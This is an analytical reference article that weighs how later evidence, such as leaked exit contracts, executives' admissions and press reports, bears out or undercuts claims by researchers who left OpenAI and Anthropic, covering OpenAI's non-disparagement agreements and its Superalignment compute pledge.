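# How later evidence bore out or undercut departing AI safety researchers' claims

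## What departing researchers claimed, and how a claim can be checked

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2020, dozens of researchers employed to keep those models safe have left these labs. Many made departure claims, which are statements about a lab's conduct or plans that someone makes when leaving it or soon after. Later evidence, including lawsuits and the labs' own admissions, helps check some of these claims but not others.

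Jan Leike made one of the most quoted claims on 17 May 2024, just after resigning from OpenAI. He had been head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) and had co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to find ways of controlling future AI smarter than humans. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Goldman and Kahn (2024) took their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, from that post.

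The whole statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI*, is longer and more mixed than that line. Leike began with his team's research and his affection for his colleagues. He said he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this work. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". He believed much more effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, resistance to attack, alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. He feared that OpenAI was not on course to get these right. For some months his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes short of compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips), and the research had become harder and harder. He called building smarter-than-human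 machines inherently dangerous. After the sentence about shiny products, he urged OpenAI to put safety first on its way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the company defines roughly as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work). He closed by telling the staff that he was counting on them.

Evidence could test some of these claims. The claim about compute is the easiest to check, since a company can look up who asked for chips and who got them. "Processes" presumably included the reviews that a model passes before release, and the date of a review can be compared with the launch date. Priorities are harder to check because no single record shows them, though budgets, staffing and how the company handles a launch scheduled before a test is finished all give some indication. No company record could settle whether the culture had soured, whether OpenAI was "on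 a trajectory", or whether the whole enterprise is inherently dangerous.

Leike said that his team was sometimes short of compute. He did not mention any commitment, though thezvi summarises him as saying that OpenAI had dishonoured its public compute commitments. Other people accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, and that claim needs its own evidence.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". In a longer joint reply, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, pointed to the safety work before GPT-4's release and to the company's Preparedness Framework, and accepted that the safety bar might delay future releases. Altman did not mention compute in either reply.

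### Five kinds of claim

Leike's post mixes several sorts of assertion, as most departure claims do, and each sort calls for different evidence.

Some claims report an event. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. Anyone with the staff lists could check this count name by name. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its record but did not address the count.

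Checking a claim that a lab broke a promise requires establishing what the lab promised and what it then did. The result often depends on how the promise was worded. OpenAI's published pledge of compute to the Superalignment team included a figure. Kokotajlo also called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022", which was to study the long-term risks, win voluntary commitments and use them as a model for legislation. Goldman cites no text in which OpenAI committed itself to that plan, so critics and defenders could still dispute whether it had made a promise at all.

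Some claims are that a lab puts one thing before another, and Leike's "backseat" claim is the clearest example. The group around Dario Amodei that left OpenAI to found Anthropic implied something similar. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic has long pitched itself as the more safety-minded company. Such claims can be very vague. Rosie Campbell told her OpenAI colleagues in late 2024 that "some of the shifts" of the past year had unsettled her, and Futurism could only guess which ones. Mrinank Sharma's farewell letter to Anthropic, which appeared in *Why I Left Anthropic* under the name mrinank, described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" but no occasion when anyone had given in to it.

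Showing that someone was dishonest is harder than showing that a statement was false, because it also requires evidence of what the speaker knew at the time. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, wrote a letter about SB 1047. The Decoder quotes them as saying they resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. They also wrote that the company's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith.

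Some claims were forecasts. Kokotajlo said he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, so his forecast cannot be checked until then. Zoë Hitzig's can be checked sooner. She resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's published principles but feared that later ones would not, because the revenue would give the company a reason to override its own rules. Later advertisements can be compared with those principles. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, gave no such standard when he told his followers, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the pace of development terrified him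 and that labs willing to cut corners trap the careful ones in "a really bad equilibrium".

Not every claim fits the scheme. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he distinguished this from whether they were on track to be ready in time. He was judging the labs' current readiness for a future that nobody has seen.

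Readers also mistake one kind of claim for another. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he charged that neither it nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly", as quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). His charge against Anthropic is mostly a forecast, based on a claim about priorities, though it sounds like a report of misconduct. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The headline of Huamani's article refers to what he saw in three years at "the lab", but those years covered both companies, and he had been at Anthropic for four months.

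| Date | Person | Lab | Exit | Claim in brief | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Dario Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI | Resigned | By implication, a safer lab was needed; founded Anthropic | Huamani |
| February 2024 | William Saunders | OpenAI | Resigned | None at first; in August, lost trust in OpenAI | thezvi; The Decoder |
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Dismissed | Said afterwards that security was too weak | thezvi, for the dismissal |
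| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Resigned | OpenAI would not act responsibly near AGI | Kokotajlo |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Resigned | No complaint; confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI | Goldman and Kahn |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Resigned | Safety came after products; team short of compute | thezvi |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Resigned | No lab is ready for AGI; publishing limits too tight for him | Brundage |
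| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Resigned | Unsettling changes; current safety approach may not suffice | Futurism |
| January 2025 (announced) | Steven Adler | OpenAI | Resigned | Racing pushes every lab to speed up | Fortune |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Resigned | Constant pressure to set values aside | mrinank |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Resigned | Advertising will erode OpenAI's own rules | DT Next |
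| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Resigned | Both labs are racing and gambling with lives | The Next Web |

Aschenbrenner is the only person in the table whom a lab dismissed. OpenAI dismissed him and his colleague Pavel Izmailov on the same day, saying that both had leaked confidential information. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety, but he is included because he gave safety as his reason for leaving.

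### What counts as evidence

The strongest evidence is a lab's admission or an authentic document, such as a contract, an internal email, or a system card (a lab's report on a model's safety tests and their results). An admission carries weight because it goes against the lab's interest. A lab's statements in its own favour count only as much as those of any other named source with a stake. Admissions can be narrower than they sound. Altman conceded that much work lay ahead, which almost any company would say about safety, but he did not concede that products had come first.

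Sworn testimony ranks next. Much of it comes from depositions, which lawyers take before a trial and may later play or read in court. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can press them for details. But memory fades, and many witnesses in these cases have money or reputation at stake. Named sources rank below sworn testimony, though readers can at least ask how those sources would know what they claim.

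Anonymous sources rank lower still because, although the reporter knows who they are, the reader cannot tell what they saw or whether two articles rely on the same person. For example, thezvi writes that the news site TechCrunch "confirms" OpenAI's failure to honour its compute commitments. The passage he quotes relies on one unnamed member of the team, so it is a useful lead but falls well short of confirmation.

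An allegation in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, ranks last because the plaintiff's lawyers write it to win the case and no one has tested it yet. Any genuine emails attached to the complaint still rank as documents.

From this ranking follow five grades for a claim. They are this reference's own, and no court or regulator uses them.

- *Borne out*: the lab has admitted the claim, or authentic documents show it.
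- *Corroborated*: people other than the claimant, with their own knowledge, support the claim, but the lab has not admitted it and no public document settles it.
- *Disputed*: the claimant and the lab give accounts that conflict, and nothing public decides between them.
- *Untested*: no later evidence bears on the claim, or the claim is too vague for any to do so.
- *Undercut*: later evidence counts against the claim or against an important part of it.

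Each claim is graded separately, so one farewell post can receive several grades. A grade of "untested" doesn't mean a claim is doubtful. Sharma's letter receives that grade partly because he set out his concerns in two internal documents that, according to a footnote, he can't share under his confidentiality agreements. A lab's silence doesn't make a claim "disputed" either. For example, The Next Web found no corporate response from Anthropic the day after Coxon's announcement.

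### Two tests

Evidence that fits a claim does little to support it if the evidence would have looked much the same had the claim been false.

According to Goldman and Kahn, Bloomberg reported on the day of Leike's post that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold it into the company's wider research. That fits the view that safety had become less of a priority, but a company that cared a great deal about the work might also have spread the remaining staff around after both of the team's leaders resigned within days of each other. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the staff had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects.

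Probability theory puts the point exactly. The odds that a claim is true, after new evidence E, equal the earlier odds multiplied by

P(E if the claim is true) / P(E if the claim is false).

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that OpenAI would have dissolved the team with probability 0.9 if Leike was right and 0.6 if he was wrong. The dissolution is then 1.5 times as likely if he was right, which moves even odds only to three to two. If the probabilities of finding a log of refused compute requests were 0.5 and 0.05, finding one would move even odds to ten to one. With these numbers, the log would be much stronger evidence than the dissolution, though less likely to turn up.

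The other test is whether a supporting source knows the matter independently of the claimant. As Coxon's case shows, a source can pass this test for one statement and fail it for another. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon "is correct" that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He knows the state of that research from his own work, and as a current employee he has little to gain by saying there is no plan. But he did not endorse the charge of irresponsibility, and he believes that Anthropic "is trying its best". He also put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but that estimate is a statement of his belief, not a measurement.

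Hitzig had inside knowledge of how OpenAI built and priced its models, but when she wrote in her essay that the company already tuned ChatGPT for daily active users, she was citing press reports. Quoting her as confirmation of those reports would count one source twice. Kokotajlo told Goldman that it felt as if Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power", but acknowledged that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

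Some claims can be checked against independent accounts. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish. Two months later Brundage, who had helped to write the company's publication rules, said that their constraints were one reason he was leaving. Fortune (2024) reported him as saying that OpenAI had imposed "increasingly restrictive limits". In his own post, which was milder, he wrote that some constraints were reasonable but that for him they had "become too much". His account corroborates the claim that the rules held researchers back, but the claim about lobbyists rests on Kokotajlo's account alone.

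Departing researchers' financial sacrifices and remaining stakes bear on their sincerity, but don't show whether their claims about a lab are correct. Kokotajlo gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth, by thezvi's account, rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). He still holds OpenAI stock, and when a Stanford professor asked him why, he said he liked the money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

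Praise and silence need the same scrutiny as criticism. Sutskever said he was confident in OpenAI when he left. Saunders resigned in February 2024 and said "no comment" when later asked why, but that August he signed a letter about lost trust. When the two men left, OpenAI was still asking departing employees to accept a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company, or lose equity they had already earned. Under those terms, an employee who was afraid to speak might well post the same farewell as one who was content.

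## Exit agreements that barred criticism

An employee who resigned from OpenAI in early 2024 received a separation letter and a contract called a General Release. The news site Vox published copies that May. OpenAI paid its staff partly in "units", a form of share in a holding company. A quarter of the units normally vested after the first year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) told anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

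The General Release was that release of claims. Much of it was ordinary. The employee gave up the right to sue over almost anything that had happened at work, as people who accept severance pay often do. But OpenAI offered no severance pay. Under clause 1, the employee's only benefit from signing was keeping the units that had already vested.

Clause 14, the non-disparagement clause, barred disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party if the speaker made them in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It protected OpenAI's officers, employees and investors as well as the company, and it had no end date and no exception for true criticism. Clause 10 required the employee to keep the terms secret for ever from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and made the employee liable if any of them talked. Because the ban on criticism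 was one of the terms, departing employees could not explain their silence without breaking the agreement. Under clause 11, OpenAI could claim damages for a breach and take back the equity, so employees who signed could still lose their units.

Departing employees had 60 days to sign the contract and keep their units, but the contract became void if they did not sign it within seven days. Anyone who needed longer to find a lawyer would have had to get a new contract from OpenAI. Vox found that the company resisted requests for more time. One OpenAI representative told an employee who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity", and added that the company was doing things by the book. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

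### How refusal put the equity at risk

The letter got its force from OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs one of the companies through which staff hold their equity. Under section 7.5(c), on page 51, departing employees who do not sign a release within 60 days lose all their units, effective the day they left, and must return any payments received on the units since then. The section requires only a release of legal claims and does not mention criticism. But the release must be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which allowed OpenAI to add a ban on criticism to a document that departing employees already had to sign to keep their units.

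OpenAI could also make the units very hard to sell. It is a private company, so former employees cannot sell their units on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises or approves. Under section 7.9, the holding company's manager, which is an OpenAI company, decides who may take part. Vox described a former employee who refused the first agreement and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and said he would be shut out of all future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned the units but had no obvious way to sell them.

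Vox also reported that OpenAI could wipe out the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. Sections 7.3(b) and 7.5(d) of the Aestas agreement are narrower. They allow this mainly for cause, or when the company decides in good faith that keeping the person as a member would be materially adverse to its interests. A company might still try to apply that wording to a persistent critic, whether or not the critic had signed.

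### Kokotajlo refuses, and the agreement becomes public

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He believed he was giving up his vested equity, which he estimated at 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had refused, he could publicly describe the choice between signing and losing equity, while anyone who had signed risked losing their equity by describing it.

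On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported for Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, that she had seen the exit agreement, which banned criticism of OpenAI for life and threatened vested equity. After she published, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality".

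Altman went further the next day. He wrote on X that OpenAI's earlier exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, that it should never have been there, and that he was embarrassed by it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have", he added. The claim that OpenAI made leavers choose between their right to criticise and their vested equity is *borne out* by his admission and the published contracts. Few departure claims have such good evidence, and the company conceded the main point after about a day.

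The practice also went back years. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the equity provision dated from 2019. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from May 2024, traces the lifelong ban on criticism to 2017 or earlier. Both dates can be right, because OpenAI had no equity to offer until it created its for-profit arm in 2019.

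### What the signatures prove

It is harder to establish whether the leaders knew about the provision. Kwon wrote in the same message that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault. Like Altman, he said in effect that the provision had escaped notice. On 22 May, Vox published company documents that made this hard to believe of at least some executives.

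| Document | Date | Who signed for OpenAI | What it provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people; Jason Kwon, as general counsel | Leavers must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
| General Release | 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Leavers keep vested units in return for signing, and may not criticise OpenAI |
| Aestas agreement | 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive, three times | Leavers who sign no release lose their units; the manager chooses who may sell |

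Kwon's signature is the most awkward for the company because the letter is short, the condition is in plain English, and checking such letters is part of a general counsel's job. Executives do sign standard forms without rereading them, so he may have overlooked the sentence. But the company sent the letter to people as they left, while its representatives were emailing them about what would happen if they didn't sign.

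Altman's signatures are only weak evidence that he knew of the power to cancel units. He signed the Aestas agreement, which contained that power, 13 months before he denied knowing of it. He signed once for Aestas's manager and twice under a power of attorney for the members, the people and companies that held the equity. The signatures show that he approved the contract, but not that he had read the clause on page 51. A chief executive would have signed whether he knew the clause well or trusted his lawyers. His name is also missing from the two exit papers, the documents his denial was about. Gizmodo wrote that the leak suggested Altman did know, but it relied on the same documents, so its report is not independent evidence.

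When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, the company did not answer directly. Kwon sent an apology for the distress caused to former staff. Somebody at OpenAI must have chosen to make the threat about tender offers after the first threat failed, but Vox could not establish who had authorised it.

The claim that leaders knew therefore needs two grades. It is *borne out* that senior people at OpenAI knew of the provision before the press did, because Kwon admitted that the team had found it about a month earlier. Whether Altman knew before then is *disputed*. Critics infer from a contract with his name on it that he did. He says he did not, and the contract is consistent with both accounts.

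### The release, and whether OpenAI ever took anyone's equity

OpenAI's remedy went further than Altman's first apology. In a statement to Vox, the company said it was "incredibly sorry", that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and that it would release former employees from the clauses they had signed unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. On 23 May it wrote to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, few former employees had publicly confirmed their release by the end of May.

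The company did not promise at that point to let non-signers sell. When Vox asked about people who would not sign, a company spokesperson said that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not address the question.

No public evidence appears to contradict OpenAI's statement that it never took back vested equity. Vox had hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reported threats but no cancellation. After the release, a former employee who had lost units would have been free to complain and had good reason to. On the company's account, Kokotajlo lost nothing, although he said publicly that he had to surrender the money to leave without signing. He left in April, so his 60 days to sign could not have run out before the end of May, and OpenAI promised on 23 May to leave vested units alone. He could not have known when he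 refused that OpenAI would make this promise.

OpenAI's record of not cancelling departing employees' equity is weaker evidence of good intentions than the company made it sound. According to Vox, most departing employees signed under pressure, and OpenAI had no reason to cancel the equity of those who signed. Whether it would have taken equity from someone who refused is therefore untested. OpenAI threatened to do so in writing, but withdrew the threat under public pressure before the deadline in the best-known case had passed.

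### The complaint to the securities regulator

Some OpenAI insiders thought the agreements were unlawful as well as harsh. On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about a formal complaint they had already filed. The Washington Post (2024) obtained the letter and reported on it on 13 July. The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026*, 2026).

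The lawyers alleged four violations: OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, the agreements themselves were secret, and employees had to give up the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. Readers can compare the list with the General Release that Vox had published.

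The contract only partly matches the complaint. Clause 10 made the terms secret, and clause 12 required leavers to get the chief operating officer's written consent before disclosing confidential information. But under clause 5, nothing in the contract prevented employees from filing charges with a state or federal agency or giving it information. This counts against the first two allegations, at least for this version of the contract. Clause 5 also required employees to waive any money that might result if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. Lawyers could argue about whether this waiver covered SEC awards, because the SEC pays those itself and a later clause refers only to money "from OpenAI". The complaint also covered employment contracts and other papers, which may have had worse terms.

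OpenAI had already begun to change its exit papers by then. The whistleblowers' lawyers argued that this should not end the matter. They cited the SEC's first case of this type, in 2015, when it penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) called the contracts illegal without qualification, but the firm was acting for the whistleblowers and no court or regulator had ruled on the contracts' legality.

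On 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. He requested answers and records by 15 August.

No SEC order or settlement with OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public, so the allegation that they broke the law remains untested. The lack of public action is weak evidence about the merits, because the commission does not usually announce inquiries that it closes without action. The commission was still enforcing the rule on 22 May 2026, when, according to Morrison Foerster, it brought a settled case against the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting misconduct.

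### Anthropic's own clauses

Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, had also used secret non-disparagement clauses. This came out on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers, after Oliver Habryka, one of its administrators, wrote that he was confident from private information that Anthropic had used them. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had "historically included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements", and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June because their routine use conflicted with its mission.

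McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied such a clause to vested equity. No known case contradicts him, and even Habryka said he was not aware of the company withholding equity as OpenAI had threatened to. A departing employee who turned down Anthropic's terms would lose the payment offered on departure but keep the pay they had already earned.

McCandlish was less accurate about secrecy. He said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause. But Neel Nanda published the wording of his agreement in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, and it explicitly required both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. Nanda had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, and signed in return for cash, with no equity at stake. When forum members pressed the point, McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential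 non-disparagement agreement. The claim that Anthropic had used concealed clauses is therefore *borne out*, and the suggestion that the problem was unclear drafting is *undercut*, at least in Nanda's case.

Nanda's agreement was milder than OpenAI's in other ways. The ban on disparagement bound Anthropic as well as him, with exceptions for whistleblowing under British law and for reports to the police or a regulator. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to explain the contract and negotiate changes, although Nanda did not ask to remove the secrecy requirement. He later wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

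Anthropic's remedy was at first narrower than OpenAI's. The company told everyone who had signed that they could now disclose having done so, and promised not to enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. It did not release them from the clauses, and said it would keep honouring its own obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. Nanda asked for a full release and got one. He then wrote that he had nothing very disparaging to say and was broadly a fan of the company, but worried about its willingness to advance AI capabilities and so worsen the race between labs.

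## The computing power promised to the Superalignment team

OpenAI made one of its most measurable safety promises in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its compute to the problem of controlling AI smarter than humans. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the Superalignment team never received anything close to that much. His sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

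Four days earlier, Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, had made the smaller claim that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". That could be true even if OpenAI had kept its promise.

### What OpenAI promised

Leike and Sutskever made the pledge on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's post *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), and worded it in two ways. They first announced the new team and said OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, they promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence. Readers could disagree about how much compute this was, when OpenAI had to provide it and who would get it.

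The words "secured to date" are the least doubtful part of the promise. Leike told Filan (2023) that month, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that they covered all the computing power OpenAI then had access to or had ordered. When Filan asked whether the team would keep the same proportion as the company acquired more, Leike said that it depended how things went. OpenAI had therefore promised a share of its 2023 computing power, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. Many people thought the promise was larger. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, introduced his own interview with Leike by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources.

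The phrase "over the next four years" caused more confusion. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody at OpenAI ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

OpenAI also did not promise all the compute to one team. In the announcement, it called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and a team that was good at running things at scale might then use most of the compute to apply it. Giving the Superalignment team little compute would therefore not have broken the pledge if other teams were using large amounts on the same problem.

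Leike also gave reasons to expect a slow start. He had about 20 people in July 2023 and thought he might have 30 by the end of the year. The team still had to work out how to use so much compute wisely, and he told Wiblin that none of their methods was ready to run at scale. He thought they might need much less than the 20%, or much more.

But Leike presented the figure as one that OpenAI could deliver. When Filan asked why the company had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%, Leike said it had wanted a number large enough to show that it was serious, but that a much larger one could have led people to ask whether OpenAI could realistically keep its word and still train frontier models. He was confident that the team would get more computing power if it had a good plan for using it.

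### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. Instead, the team got far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chip capacity for new projects. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though its total compute never came near the promised 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published one set of experiments in December 2023, in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

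OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and neither did McGrew or Murati.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five of them supported Leike's account and said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing inside the company to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts can be true, because an existing shortage could have worsened after November. But losing Sutskever could not explain a shortage that dated from the team's start in July, which would suggest that the company never budgeted for the pledge.

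An April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz cited four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, who said that its actual resources were between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

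According to the same passage, Leike complained to Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, she was conceding that the company had promised something it could not deliver. The remark would also support the source who dated the shortage to the team's first days. But it comes from an account of a private conversation, not from a document or a public statement. Leike told the New Yorker on the record that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool".

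The claim that Leike's team ran short of compute is *corroborated*. Two groups of reporters working about two years apart heard much the same thing from people in a position to know, and it fits what Leike said under his own name. Fortune's six sources and the New Yorker's four may not be ten different people, because only about 25 people remained on the team when OpenAI closed it and some of them may have spoken to both publications. Tech Brew also gave the figure of 1 to 2%, but it was summarising the New Yorker and is not a separate source.

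### How far 1 to 2% would go

The 20% pledge and The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2% are shares of different totals, so the gap between them does not by itself establish a breach. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute while the team was at work, when that total was presumably growing.

The amount of computing OpenAI promised depends on how the pledge is read, as an invented example shows. Suppose that OpenAI's fleet in July 2023, including chips on order, could do 100 units of computing a year, and that the next year's fleet could do 250. A fifth of the 2023 fleet is 20 units a year. On a strong reading, OpenAI promised 20 units in each of the four years, while on a weak reading it promised 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly. Between 1 and 2% of the larger fleet is 2.5 to 5 units a year.

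| Reading of the pledge | Units owed in the second year | Would 2.5 to 5 units be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the whole fleet as it grows | 50 | No |
| Strong: a fifth of the 2023 fleet every year | 20 | No |
| Weak: a fifth of the 2023 fleet, spread evenly over four years | 5 | Only at the very top |
| The same total, with most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | Yes, but 14 to 17 units would fall due in the fourth year |

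If the team's share of the current fleet is *s* and the fleet has grown by a factor of *g* since July 2023, the team is getting the equivalent of *s* × *g* of the 2023 fleet. The weak reading requires *s* × *g* to reach 5%, and the strong reading requires 20%. With a 2% share, the fleet would need to have grown 2.5 times to meet the weak reading and ten times to meet the strong one. With a 1% share, those figures double to five and twenty. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, and its fleet is very unlikely to have grown tenfold in that time. The strong reading therefore probably wasn't met, while the weak one depends on growth figures that outsiders don't have. If most of the team's chips were old, it also got less computing power than a count of its chips would suggest.

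Kahn's sources told him that the team never got anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. This does not rule out the weak reading either, because a team that got 5% would fit that description.

The refused requests are more damaging to OpenAI than the percentage, because a new team still learning how to use its compute would have had a small budget at first under any reading of the promise, as Leike had predicted. This team had projects ready and asked for chips to run them, and according to the sources, OpenAI refused while the team was far below the promised level. OpenAI might also have refused if it meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, but Murati's reported remark counts against any such plan. If the promise allowed that schedule, the deadline is July 2027, so nobody can yet prove that OpenAI has missed it.

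### How OpenAI restated the pledge

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about reports on OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it did give to safety research. Their wording was looser than OpenAI's pledge, because it left out "secured to date" and referred to AI safety in general rather than work on superintelligence.

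Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman followed with a post on X, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. "As we said last July", he wrote, OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

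Altman's version of the pledge was broader than the one OpenAI made in July 2023. He was right that the compute was never for one team alone, as both the announcement and Leike's interview with Wiblin confirm. But OpenAI had pledged it for superintelligence alignment, wherever in the company people worked on it. Altman's version also covered work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. In the announcement, OpenAI listed that work separately and described the new team's work as an addition to it.

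The change could make a large difference to the total. Leike had told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models, which his old alignment team used to do, had spread to many other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. If OpenAI counts the compute for that work as a safety effort, it could reach 20% without giving any more compute to the problem it named in 2023.

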